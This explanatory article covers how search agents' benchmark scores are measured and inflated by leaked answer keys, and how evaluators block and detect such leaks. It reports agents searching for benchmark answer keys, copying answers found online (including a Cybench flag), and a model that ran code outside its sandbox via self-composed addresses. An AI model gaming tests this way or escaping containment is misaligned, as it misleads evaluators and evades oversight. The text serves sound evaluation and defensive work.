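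The researchers ran DeepSeek closed-book with its reasoning mode turned off. A model that reasons before answering can check candidate answers against the clues in the question, so DeepSeek's closed-book score is probably too low, which would overstate its gain from search.

### High closed-book scores on search benchmarks

The researchers ran six models closed-book on four benchmarks: BrowseComp, its Chinese-language counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, HLE, and GAIA, a set of tasks for assistants that can use tools. Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, pass@4 averaged 38.9% and ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%, the score of Kimi K2.6 on BrowseComp-ZH. Seed 2.0 scored 50.2% on HLE.

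On HLE, search added 5.8 points for MiniMax M2.5, 8.0 for Seed 2.0 and 9.0 for Kimi K2.6. HLE's organisers asked for questions that searching would not answer, so small gains are less surprising there than they would be on BrowseComp.

*LiveBrowseComp* attributes these results to what it calls intrinsic knowledge dependence, in which an agent comes up with a likely answer from its weights and uses search mainly to confirm it. The paper does not equate this with contamination. A model that has never seen BrowseComp may still know enough about films, universities and football clubs to answer some of its questions.

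### When the supporting documents are gone

For the blocked run, the researchers used BrowseComp-Plus, a subset of BrowseComp with a fixed, labelled document collection. They removed the documents that supported the answers, leaving documents that were irrelevant or only looked relevant.

All six models did worse than they had without search, and their average pass@4 fell from 26.1% to 6.2%. MiniMax M2.5, which had the best closed-book score at 44.5%, dropped to 8.0%, and Kimi K2.6 fell from 25.5% to 2.3%. GLM 5.1 had the best blocked score, 9.4%.

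The researchers conclude that fruitless searching leads agents to abandon correct answers they already had. That is plausible, but differences between the prompts could produce the same result. In the closed-book prompt, the researchers told the model to commit to its best answer and make an educated guess when unsure. In the standard search prompt, they told it to investigate rigorously, cross-check sources, avoid unsupported speculation, and answer once it had enough information. A model that found nothing might then withhold an answer it would have guessed closed-book.

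A run with the search prompt and a tool that always returns an empty page would help separate the two explanations. If scores stayed near C, the misleading documents would explain the drop. If scores fell close to B, the instructions or the failed searches would be enough to explain it.

The researchers also traced where the agents' search queries came from. They called a query model-originated if its key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and retrieval-originated if it first appeared in a search result. More than half of every model's queries were model-originated, and the share rose above 60% in later search rounds.

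This fits their account but is weak evidence for it. BrowseComp questions give a list of clues about an unnamed person or thing, and a good human researcher would also think of candidates and look them up. A name that first appears in the model's reasoning could be a remembered answer or one of several guesses the model later rejected.

The researchers' more damaging finding is that agents usually don't use the good documents they retrieve. After an agent retrieved a document that supported the answer, the evidence appeared in its reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds only 24.7% of the time for GLM 5.1 and 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2, the highest of the four models they list. Agents can therefore gain little from search even when it finds supporting documents.

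### Questions about the last 90 days

If models score well closed-book because they already know the facts, they should do badly on facts from after their training. To check this, the researchers wrote the LiveBrowseComp benchmark, a control set of 335 questions that each depend on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the set was built.

They took events from databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes. They dropped events whose details might still change, such as a film's box-office total, and widely covered events, which could reach a model quickly through later training. Professional annotators then wrote questions in the style of BrowseComp. In one, the model must name a film from a description of its two production companies, its theme and the artist who both directed it and played the lead.

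Three other people tried to answer each question with a search engine, and the researchers discarded the question if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes. The researchers also discarded questions that people could answer from older pages.

All 11 models tested scored below 2% closed-book. With search, their avg@4 ranged from 28.0% to 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper reports a drop of 25 to 40 points from BrowseComp, but in its table DeepSeek v3.2 fell by only 13.8 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 23.1. The other nine models fell by 27.0 to 35.8 points.

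The LiveBrowseComp questions do not seem harder for people than the BrowseComp ones. A separate group of annotators, who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, solved 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions they tried and 30% of those from BrowseComp. The agents often finished BrowseComp questions within a few steps, as one would expect if they already suspected the answer and only had to confirm it. They did this less often on LiveBrowseComp.

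The size of each model's drop fits the explanation less well. If lost knowledge were the main cause, the models with the highest closed-book scores should have fallen the most. GLM 5.1's closed-book score on BrowseComp-Plus was about half of MiniMax M2.5's, but GLM 5.1 fell by 34.1 points and MiniMax M2.5 by 32.4. Other things could contribute to the drop. All the agents used the same search service, which may cover recent and obscure pages poorly. BrowseComp had also been public for a year, long enough for its answers to spread to other websites.

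The paper also overstates how much the rankings changed. The rank correlation between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp was 0.74, lower than the 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH but still fairly high. Much of the change came from DeepSeek v3.2, which rose from last of the 11 models on BrowseComp to sixth on LiveBrowseComp. With 335 questions, a score near 40% has a margin of error of up to five points, so some of the smaller changes in rank could be due to chance.

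A control set like this also goes out of date. Its facts are from early 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives that model a knowledge cutoff of June 2026. An evaluator would have to repeat the closed-book run before using the set with a model that recent.

### Comparing probabilities instead of answers

C and R count right answers. A model can give the same right answer in both runs while the documents make it much more confident, or have no effect on it at all. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *RePCS*, tried to measure this for each question. Their method runs the model on the question alone and on the question with retrieved passages, then compares the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs:

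Z = Σ P(with passages) × log [P(with passages) / P(without passages)]

The sum is over the possible outputs. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the passages don't change the output probabilities and grows as they change them more. The method flags a question as memorized when Z is below a threshold.

Suppose an evaluator gives Alder and Birch the lighthouse survey and the keeper's log, and counts only two outcomes, the correct answer of 153,202 and anything else. Alder, which was trained on the answer, gives it a probability of 0.90 without the documents and 0.95 with them. Birch's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.95. With natural logarithms, Z is about 0.02 for Alder and 4.2 for Birch.

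Le and colleagues set the threshold using 500 questions whose answers the model could not have learned in training, so that only 5% of them fell below it. They tested the method on 10,000 questions about wireless networks, half of them labelled contaminated. It gave a contaminated question a lower Z than a clean one 91.8% of the time. A threshold that caught 95% of the contaminated questions also wrongly flagged 1,786 of the 5,000 clean ones.

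These results provide little evidence about real contamination because the labels were simulated. The researchers labeled a question contaminated if its answer was in an existing database of network facts, and clean if it depended on measurements added after the models' training. They did not establish that the models had memorized the questions they labeled contaminated. The models, including InstructGPT and CodeGen, are also several generations old.

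Z will also be low if the model learned the answer from general training text, or if the retrieved passages are useless and the model correctly ignores them. Le and colleagues describe the method as black-box, but it needs the model's output probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

### Frontier models on Humanity's Last Exam

The comparison is easiest to make for leading models on HLE, because developers often publish HLE scores both with and without tools. The table shows Anthropic's September figures for its three newest models. The figures for Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 are earlier ones that R&D World (2026) collected from the developers. The DeepSeek figures are the company's own, as listed in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*.

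| Model | No tools, C | With tools, R | Gain in points | (R − C) / (1 − C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | 10% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 18% |

Among the Claude models, the gain from search shrinks as the closed-book score rises. Having less room to improve doesn't fully explain this, because Fable 5.1 also corrects a smaller share of the questions it missed without search. The questions a strong model still gets wrong may be ones that no web page helps with.

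DeepSeek's model has a closed-book score close to GPT-5.5's but gains far more with tools. It may be better at using tools, its tools may have been better, or it may have found leaked answers. Anthropic blocks sites known to discuss HLE and checks transcripts for answers copied from them, but DeepSeek's published table does not describe its tools.

These gains come from more than search, because Anthropic's tools also include code execution, which helps with calculations whether or not the model looks anything up. To isolate the effect of search, an evaluator would have to leave code execution on in both runs.

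Small gains also depend on who ran the test. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 55.5% for Fable 5 on HLE, about two points below Anthropic's figure without tools. Subtracting the firm's score from Anthropic's score with tools would raise the gain from 6.0 points to 8.3, so both scores should come from the same tester and setup.

Refusals also complicate the comparison. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of HLE questions in independent tests because of its safety restrictions. Artificial Analysis had the older Opus 4.8 answer those questions instead. Marking refusals as wrong lowers C even where the model knows the answer, and it distorts the gain if the model refuses more often in one run than in the other.

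Sometimes the comparison is impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 57.2% with tools but no score without them, so readers can't tell how much the tools contributed.

### Memorized questions or general knowledge

A high closed-book score shows that the model did not need search for those questions, but it could have memorized the test or just known a great deal. LiveBrowseComp scores cannot distinguish between these explanations. Both the questions and the facts in LiveBrowseComp were new to the models, so a model that had memorized BrowseComp and one with broad knowledge would both have scored close to zero.

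A better control would be a set of new, unpublished questions that are as difficult as BrowseComp's and cover facts that have been public for just as long. If MiniMax M2.5 still scored around 44% closed-book, general knowledge would be the likely explanation. If its score dropped to 5%, it had probably memorized many of the original questions. The GSM1k study used the same idea for arithmetic, but a model trained on a benchmark may also get better at close imitations of it.

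An easier check is to compare models with different training cutoffs. BrowseComp appeared in April 2025. If a model whose training data ended before then scores nearly as high without search as a newer model of similar ability, leakage is not needed to explain the newer model's score. Tests for memorized text can add evidence about whether individual questions leaked.

An evaluator can also change a question so that its answer changes. If the question is about 1912 instead of 1911, Alder needs the number of days' leave the keeper took in 1912. If it still answers 153,202, it is probably repeating the published answer. Asking for the intermediate facts also helps, because a model that memorized only the final number may get the number of steps in the lighthouse (217) wrong.

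### Lucky guesses

Pass@4 gives a model four attempts at each question and counts the question as correct if any attempt is right. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing produces at least one right answer 68% of the time. BrowseComp's answers are names, titles and numbers, so random guessing almost never works, but a model that can narrow the answer to a few candidates may well get it right within four attempts.

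If each attempt has a chance p of being right and the attempts are independent, pass@4 is 1 − (1 − p)⁴. MiniMax M2.5's pass@4 of 44.5% could mean that it answers 44.5% of the questions correctly on every attempt and the rest on none, which would make its avg@4 44.5% as well. It could also mean that each attempt at each question has a 13.7% chance of being right, which would make its avg@4 13.7%. Reporting both measures, along with how many questions the model got right on all four attempts, would show which case is closer to the truth.

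The difference can be large even on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on simple tasks in groups of four related prompts. The five best models succeeded at least once in every group, but all four times in only 85.8% of groups on average. For the weakest model, the gap between the two measures was 80 points.

Consistent answers help rule out luck, but they do not show whether a model memorized the test answers or used ordinary knowledge, since it can answer reliably either way.

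### Poor search and leaked pages

A small gain from search can mean that the model already knew the answers, or that it is bad at searching. The agent's log helps show which. For each question the model missed in both runs, an evaluator can check whether it opened a document that supported the correct answer. If it did not, the search failed. If it did, the model failed to use what it found, as the agents in the BrowseComp-Plus experiment often did.

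Running the test again with the supporting documents in the prompt gives a rough upper limit for R. If the model scores 90% when given the documents and 50% when it has to find them, poor search accounts for much of the difference. If it scores 50% either way, a better search tool is unlikely to help much.

A large gain also needs checking, because R − C can include questions the model got right by finding a web page that lists the benchmark's answers. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) warns that such pages inflate the scores of search agents. If Birch is wrong closed-book but right with search because it found the copied Carrow Point dataset, R − C rises by as much as if it had found the survey and the log and done the multiplication.

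## How search agents find benchmark answers during the test

A search agent can reach a benchmark's answer key without setting out to find it. Birch, the invented agent that never trained on the Carrow Point question, might do so in five steps:

1. Birch sends the search tool a query built from the question, such as "steps keeper Carrow Point lighthouse climb 1911".
2. The search engine ranks pages partly by how well they match the query. The survey mentions the lighthouse and its steps, and the log mentions the keeper and the year. The copied dataset has every word of the query in one sentence, so it comes out near the top.
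3. Each result comes with a snippet, a short extract from the page. Dataset files often store the answer right after the question, so the snippet may already show 153,202.
4. If it doesn't, Birch opens the page and finds a record with one field for the question and another for the answer.
5. By now Birch has read the survey and made its own calculation of 217 steps, two climbs a day and 365 days, which gives 158,410. It has overlooked the keeper's twelve days of leave. The record labels 153,202 as the correct answer, so Birch drops its own figure and reports that one.

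*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* describes a case involving Tongyi Deep Research, a search agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. While working through a medical exam question, the agent found the answer on Chegg, a homework-help site. It then abandoned its own reasoning and adopted the answer from the page.

In other runs, the agent's written reasoning shows it looking for the answer key. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from agents working on BrowseComp. One agent reasoned that its question probably came from a benchmark, searched for the exact wording, and found a dataset record with the answer. Another opened a Hugging Face page because it "might contain the answer directly". The record gave the answer under three different labels, and the agent credited the record for the answer in its reasoning.

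### Where the leaked answers come from

Benchmark creators often try to keep their questions off the open web. HLE and GPQA are gated on Hugging Face, so users need permission to download them. But anyone with permission can post an open copy, and Han and colleagues found that such copies caused the leaks in their tests. Some uploaders had removed the canary string, a marker that lets developers recognise a benchmark and keep it out of their training data.

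Other leaks come from research on the benchmark. The agents that Pang and colleagues studied found answers in:

- logs of earlier evaluations, which included a previous agent's answer and whether it was right;
- another agent's full record of its searches and reasoning, posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code;
- research papers that discussed a benchmark question as a case study and printed the answer;
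- a complaint on GitHub that one of BrowseComp's stored answers misspelled a name.

Han and colleagues warned in 2025 that published logs could spread benchmark data, yet they released their own logs in full. Published logs let outsiders check an evaluation for leaks, but they also give later agents another place to find the answers.

The problem extends beyond question-answering tests to web research and hacking. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of everyday web research tasks, in which agents found the benchmark's answer on Hugging Face or in a paper. NIST, the US standards agency, checked transcripts from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges that each hide a secret string called a flag. In three instances, GPT-5 solved a challenge by finding a solution online, and OpenAI's o3 did so in one. In one of the GPT-5 instances, the model downloaded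 a write-up of the challenge and submitted the flag printed there.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* also describes a leak that came from few-shot examples rather than search. The software for running an agent on TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, came with solved examples for the prompt, and some of these were test items. The researchers noticed only when they analysed the logs after the evaluation, and they discarded the results.

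### Three Perplexity agents on HLE, SimpleQA and GPQA

Han and colleagues ran three of Perplexity's agents, Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research, in May and June 2025. They chose Perplexity because it let them block sites, limit searches to chosen sites and filter pages by date. They also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but these almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. They suspect that several of those agents' search tools could not read Hugging Face's dataset previews. The leak rates below therefore apply to Perplexity's agents in mid-2025 and may be quite different for other agents.

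To check for leaks, a short program scanned the web addresses the agent had retrieved for each question. It marked the question as contaminated if any address contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name, such as "hle" or "gpqa".

| Share contaminated | HLE | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 3.36% | 1.20% | 2.34% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.44% | 1.11% | 1.90% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3.36% | 0.99% | 4.15% |

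On HLE, this is 80 to 86 questions per agent. The GPQA figures are shares of runs, because the researchers asked each question four times.

The program misses copies on sites other than Hugging Face, and it would miss a Hugging Face copy named "humanitys-last-exam". It would also flag a Hugging Face dataset with "athletes" in its name, because that word contains "hle". Since it reads only the address, it can't establish that the page showed the answer to the question being asked. Han and colleagues say that it does not capture the full extent of the problem.

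On HLE, Sonar Pro's accuracy was over 10 percentage points higher on contaminated questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research's was 20 points higher. On SimpleQA, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro answered every contaminated question correctly, and their accuracy was about 7 points lower on the rest. With only about 50 contaminated questions per agent, that difference was not statistically significant. Sonar Deep Research scored 1.3 points higher on SimpleQA's contaminated questions than on the rest. On GPQA, the agents did no better on contaminated questions, and sometimes slightly worse.

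The effect on the total score depends on both the leak rate and the gain:

inflation of the total = share of questions that leak × gain in accuracy on those questions

For Sonar Deep Research on HLE, 3.4% × 20 points is about 0.7 points, or 17 extra correct answers out of 2,500. That is small compared with the gains from search in general, but it can change a ranking. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 were only 0.2 points apart on HLE with tools in Anthropic's September figures.

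Han and colleagues also ran the full benchmarks under other search conditions. With search turned off, Sonar Deep Research's score fell to about a third of its normal level on HLE and to less than half on SimpleQA. When the agents could search only Hugging Face, they scored well below their whole-web results on both benchmarks, so Hugging Face alone cannot account for most of the gain from search. Blocking only Hugging Face lowered the total scores only modestly, as expected with a leak rate around 3%.

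The rest of the gain may also reflect leakage, because papers, blogs and copies on other sites can contain the same questions. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA also fell when the researchers set a search cutoff just before each benchmark's release. GPQA scores barely changed under any condition, which suggests that the agents could answer most of those questions without the web.

### Pages that show the benchmark, the question or the answer

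A page about a benchmark is not necessarily a page with the answer on it. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, from June 2026, distinguishes three types of leak, each with its own detector:

- **Benchmark metadata leakage** occurs when the search results include an address associated with a benchmark. The researchers detect it by comparing addresses with a list of dataset names, hosting sites such as Hugging Face, and exam-preparation sites such as Quizlet.
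- **Question-context leakage** occurs when a retrieved page contains the question's wording, or very specific context for it, without the answer. The detector finds the longest run of text that the page and the question share, and divides its length by the length of the question.
- **Explicit answer leakage** occurs when a page contains both the question and its correct answer. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reads the page and flags it only if it has long verbatim passages from the question with the answer explicitly attached.

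In the lighthouse example, a Hugging Face search result with "carrow-point" in its address would be metadata leakage. A forum post asking how to solve the question would be question-context leakage, and the copied dataset would be explicit answer leakage.

The metadata detector is very broad. Its list includes the words "test", "question" and "quiz", so on medical questions it could flag an ordinary page about blood tests. The definition of question-context leakage is also broader than Han and colleagues' definition of contamination, because it includes the article that someone used to write the question. That article can be a legitimate source, like the lighthouse survey.

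The answer detector is more reliable. On 160 hand-labelled questions from one benchmark, it found 83% of the leaks with no false alarms. On another benchmark, about 95% of the leaks it flagged were real.

The researchers ran Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical and biological questions. MedQA comes from the US medical licensing exam, and MedMCQA from entrance exams for postgraduate medical training in India. HLE-149 is a set of 149 checked questions from HLE. The agent works in turns, each of which is one round of reasoning and searching. The table shows how often the agent saw an explicit answer, and how often its current answer was correct on the turn when it saw one and on the next turn.

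| Benchmark | Questions with answer exposed | Correct before | Correct after | Closed-book score, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 2.7% | 7.7% | 89.7% | 89.0% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 7.7% | 17.9% | 82.1% | 92.0% |
| MedMCQA | 24.3% | 19.3% | 79.5% | 72.5% |
| MedXpertQA | 0.9% | 8.0% | 48.0% | 28.5% |
| HLE-149 | 2.0% | 20.0% | 100% | 15.4% |
| Medbullets | 3.0% | 0% | 80.0% | 73.2% |

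The jumps in accuracy exaggerate how much the agent learned, because the researchers counted a turn as wrong if the agent had not yet offered an answer. On MedQA, the agent scored 89.0% with search turned off, so it probably could have answered many of the exposed questions before it saw the page. Much of the rise from 7.7% to 89.7% may be the agent committing to an answer it would have given anyway.

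Seeing the answer did not always help the agent either. The paper's introduction reports over 95% accuracy after a leak, regardless of difficulty, but on MedXpertQA the agent got only 17 of the 23 exposed questions right. One reason may be that websites sometimes list the answer options in a different order, so an agent that copies the letter "C" from the page can pick the wrong option unless it also checks the text.

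### How much sooner the agent gets it right

The researchers also estimated hazard ratios, which medical statisticians use to compare how quickly an event occurs in different groups. Here the event is the agent's first correct answer. At each turn, they compared runs that had already found a leak with runs that had not, excluding any that had already produced a correct answer. A hazard ratio of 2 means that runs with a leak are twice as likely as the others to reach the correct answer on that turn.

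For explicit answers, the ratio was between 2.2 and 2.5 on four of the benchmarks, 4.2 on MedQA and 8.9 on HLE-149. The HLE-149 figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 32) because the agent saw an answer for only three questions. The interval for Medbullets just includes 1, which would mean no effect.

Metadata leakage had a ratio below 1 on five of the six benchmarks, so runs that encountered a suspicious address were usually slower to reach a correct answer. The address probably did not cause the delay, because hard questions take more searches, and more searches turn up more suspicious addresses.

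Finding the question's text without the answer didn't consistently help agents, but it was often a sign that the answer would turn up later. On four benchmarks, an agent that had found the question was 2.5 to 6.7 times as likely to come across the explicit answer on a given later turn.

### The estimate of up to 4% inflation

The paper's main estimate is that search-time contamination can inflate scores on HLE-149 by up to 4%. This matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 questions without metadata leakage (20.8%).

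That difference is poor evidence of inflation. The search results exposed an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions. The agent got all three right, but even if it would otherwise have missed them all, the exposed answers would add only 2 points to its score. The rest of the difference comes from questions where the search results included a suspicious address but no explicit answer. With so few questions, chance could easily produce it.

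The same subtraction gives implausible results on other benchmarks. On MedQA, the agent scored 91.3% overall and 92.8% on the questions without metadata leakage, which would mean that contamination lowered its score by 1.5 points. On MedMCQA, contamination would have lowered the score by 2.9 points.

MedMCQA gives a better basis for an estimate, because the agent saw explicit answers to 507 of its 2,089 questions. The agent got 94.9% of those right and 84.7% of the rest. If the two groups were equally hard, seeing the answers added about 2.5 percentage points to its overall accuracy. But the exposed questions may have been easier or harder than the others, and this comparison doesn't measure that difference.

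### Exposure and inflation

An agent can see many answers and gain little from them. In a test on the first 100 MedQA questions, Google's search agent, Gemini Deep Research, visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of them. It scored 99% with search and 97% without. Even if the leaked pages account for the whole difference, they added only two points. Step Deep Research, another commercial agent, saw 9 answers and scored 93% with search and 92% without.

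Gemini missed only three questions without search, so leaked answers could have added at most three points. Suppose another agent scores 30% without search and then sees the answers to 60% of the questions. If it would have missed 70% of those questions, the same share as on the whole test, copying the answers adds 42 points. If it would have missed all of them, copying adds 60. The inflation therefore depends on both the leak rate and how many of the leaked questions the agent would have missed.

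Individual transcripts can be just as hard to interpret. Pang and colleagues count the BrowseComp run where the agent searched for the exact wording of its question as a deliberate search for benchmark material. But the agent had already found the answer from independent sources, so they do not conclude that the leak caused the correct answer.

### Blocking the leak and asking again

Most of these comparisons are between leaked questions and other questions, so a difference in difficulty can look like an effect of the leak. Leaked questions might be easier, because distinctive wording that leads a search engine to copies of the dataset may also lead it to legitimate sources. They might also be harder, because an agent that struggles with a question searches for longer and has more chances to come across a copy.

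Blocking the leaked pages and rerunning the same questions avoids this problem. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the contaminated questions fell by about 15%. If that is in percentage points, it would lower an overall HLE score by about half a point. The rerun also showed that contamination affected Sonar Deep Research's results on GPQA, although comparing contaminated questions with the rest had shown no benefit.

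Pang and colleagues repeated the test on BrowseComp with five openly available agents. They counted a run as leaked only if the agent had sought benchmark material and a language model confirmed that the returned content closely matched the question. They then compared the agents' accuracy on the leaked questions before and after blocking known sources of leaks.

| Agent | Leaked runs | Leaked questions, before | Leaked questions, after | Total before | Total after |
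|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 71.3% | 70.8% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 70.2% | 69.6% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 68.6% | 65.9% |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 63.4% | 58.3% |

Agents-A1 lost the most because it had both the highest leak rate and the largest drop on leaked questions. Multiplying its 11.2% leak rate by its 45.1-point drop gives an overall loss of 5.1 points. Apodex-mini encountered leaks more often than DeepSeek-V4-Flash but depended on them much less, losing a net two correct answers on its 42 leaked questions.

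Comparing a model's scores on leaked questions with its scores on other questions can badly misjudge the effect of the leaks, because the two sets may differ in difficulty. Before the blocking, Apodex-mini scored about 17 points higher on leaked questions than on the rest, but the leaks added only about 5 points. The leaked questions were easier for it, since it still got 76.2% of them right without the leaks, compared with about 64% of the others. Agents-A1's leaked questions were harder than average, so the gap was only about 32 points even though the leaks added 45.

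The order of the five agents did not change. Glasseeker-9B, which Pang and colleagues built, scored 61.6% with the blocks in place and moved ahead of Agents-A1. Pang and colleagues stood to benefit from that result, but the drop for Agents-A1 is far too large to be explained by chance on a few questions.

Rerunning is also imperfect because agents search differently each time, so some answers would change even without a block. Running the leaked questions several times both with and without the block would show how much of the change is due to chance. A block can also remove legitimate material from sites like GitHub, which would exaggerate how much the leaks helped. If it misses other copies of the answers, the rerun will understate their effect.

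Rerunning leaked questions with the leaks removed is fairer than marking every leaked answer wrong. In a correction to its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that it found 11 BrowseComp answers that the model, working as a team of agents, had reached through leaks. When Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those questions, the model still got 8 of the 11 right. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, a difference of three questions out of 1,266. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score by almost 0.9 points.

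In the single-agent version, Anthropic found three more leaked answers and marked them wrong without rerunning the questions, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. This correction is the same size as the other one but is probably too harsh, since the model might well have answered some of the three questions without the leak.

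## Blocking sources and checking what the agent read

Evaluators can repair a score after a leak by rerunning the question or marking its answer wrong, but they also try to keep the agent from finding the answer. In the lighthouse example, the benchmark's creators could have protected the Carrow Point file before posting it, and the evaluator could have filtered Birch's search results or blocked the copied page. After the run, the evaluator can check the transcript, which records Birch's searches, the pages it read and its reasoning, for leaks that these measures missed.

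### Protecting the dataset itself

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* recommends that sites hosting benchmarks require registration and permission, and that their terms forbid users to redistribute the questions. This keeps search engines away from the original file, but the protection fails if anyone with a copy posts it openly, as has happened with HLE and GPQA.

Creators can also publish the answers in encrypted form. A search engine that indexes the Carrow Point file would then find meaningless characters in place of 153,202, and neither the snippet nor the page would help Birch. But evaluators have the key, and their logs and papers may contain questions and answers in plain text.

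A page-opening tool could also look for a canary string and withhold any page that contains it, including copies at addresses nobody has reported. It would miss copies whose uploaders removed the string.

Test answers are safest when a benchmark's creators never publish them. ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles, has public training and test sets, plus a semi-private set that its organisers hold back. Anthropic first reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had trained the model only on the public training puzzles. In late 2025 it corrected the card, because the training data had also included the public test puzzles. The corrected card gives the organisers' own results on the semi-private set, the only one of the three sets that Anthropic had not trained on.

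When test questions are kept private, outsiders can't check them for mistakes, and a search agent may still send parts of each question to a search company every time it runs.

### Filtering search results and page requests

An evaluator who has no control over the dataset can still restrict the agent's tools. A blocklist needs to cover both the search tool and the tool that opens pages. If it only stopped Birch from opening the copied dataset, Birch might still read 153,202 in a search snippet. If it only filtered search results, Birch could reach the dataset through a link on another page.

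Deciding how much to block is harder. The figures in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* give a rough idea of what a very broad filter would do. The researchers recorded every question for which search returned a URL that their metadata detector flagged as suspicious, and whether the agent then saw the answer.

| Benchmark | Questions with a suspicious address | Of these, answer exposed |
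|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 1,556 | 507 (33%) |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 162 | 42 (26%) |
| Medbullets | 95 | 9 (9%) |
| MedQA | 401 | 34 (8%) |
| HLE-149 | 72 | 3 (4%) |
| MedXpertQA | 994 | 23 (2%) |

The researchers suggest treating a suspicious web address as an early warning of an answer leak. That looks reasonable for MedMCQA, which exam sites have copied for years. But on MedXpertQA, a filter that removed every such address would have changed the search results for 994 questions to prevent 23 leaks, and would have removed some ordinary medical sources.

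The figures also can't show how many leaks the filter would miss, because the researchers treat every answer leak as coming from a suspicious address. They acknowledge that sites outside their list may also hold benchmark questions.

Some tests avoid the problem because they don't need the web. In ProgramBench, an agent receives a working program and its documentation and has to write code that behaves the same way. The original programs are open source, so an agent could find their code online, and the rules forbid using the internet. A test of web research can't forbid it, so its evaluators have to choose which parts of the web to block.

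### Anthropic's procedure for Humanity's Last Exam

Anthropic describes a fairly complete set of restrictions in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1. When it ran HLE with tools, it did the following:

1. It applied a blocklist of sources known to discuss HLE to both the search tool and the page-opening tool.
2. It let the model open only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, such as search results or links on pages it had opened.
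3. It had a second model, Claude Opus 5, review every transcript and flag any run that seemed to have taken an answer from an HLE-specific source.
4. It marked the confirmed cases wrong.

Anthropic introduced the second restriction because it found in internal testing that a model free to compose its own web addresses could get code to run outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Although the restriction wasn't introduced to prevent answer leaks, it also supports the blocklist by stopping the model from trying guessed addresses for copies of HLE. The drawback is that the model can't open a standard reference page, even if it can produce the correct address, until a search or link turns the page up.

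The transcript review is meant to catch pages not yet on the blocklist. It targets only HLE-specific sources, so a model can still use the scientific article a question is based on.

The review's accuracy is harder to judge because the card's HLE section doesn't give the number of flagged runs, the number Anthropic confirmed, or how it confirmed them. Another language-model detector, the one in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, missed about one leak in six on the benchmark where people had labelled every case. If 30 leaked answers got past Anthropic's blocklist and its reviewer missed the same share, five would remain, adding at most 0.2 percentage points to a score on 2,500 questions.

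These were the arrangements in September. The list or the review may have changed for Claude Fable 5.2, the successor Anthropic released in November.

### What is on the list

The blocklist has 73 entries. Forty each cover a whole site, and the other 33 each cover a single page or section. Anthropic doesn't give a reason for each entry, so the grouping and explanations below are inferences from the addresses.

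| Kind of source | Entries | Likely reason for blocking it |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset hosts and their mirrors | 11 | They can hold the complete file of questions and answers. |
| HLE's organisers | 5 | Their pages present the benchmark and may show sample questions. |
| Study-help and document-sharing sites | 4 | Users upload questions with worked solutions. |
| Papers and academic pages | 5 | Authors print benchmark questions as examples. |
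| Research projects and evaluation tools | 16 | Developers post results, sample answers and agent logs. |
| News, blogs, wikis and social posts | 18 | Writers quote questions when they discuss scores. |
| Code search | 4 | Someone may have saved the questions in a public code repository. |
| Web archives and services that pass on other sites' pages | 10 | They can show a copy of a page that is blocked at its own address. |

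Nine of the 11 entries for dataset hosts are for Hugging Face. Two are its own addresses, and the other seven appear to be mirrors run by other people. Another seven entries in the list are different addresses for a single web archive. Much of the list is therefore there because the same material is available in several places, and an evaluator has to find each one.

Blocklist entries vary widely in breadth. Anthropic blocks all of Hugging Face but only one article on the website of the journal *Nature*, and it blocks GitHub's search pages but not all of GitHub. A broad entry is safer when new copies keep appearing on the same site, but it also blocks useful material, such as Hugging Face's technical documentation, which an agent might need for a question about machine learning.

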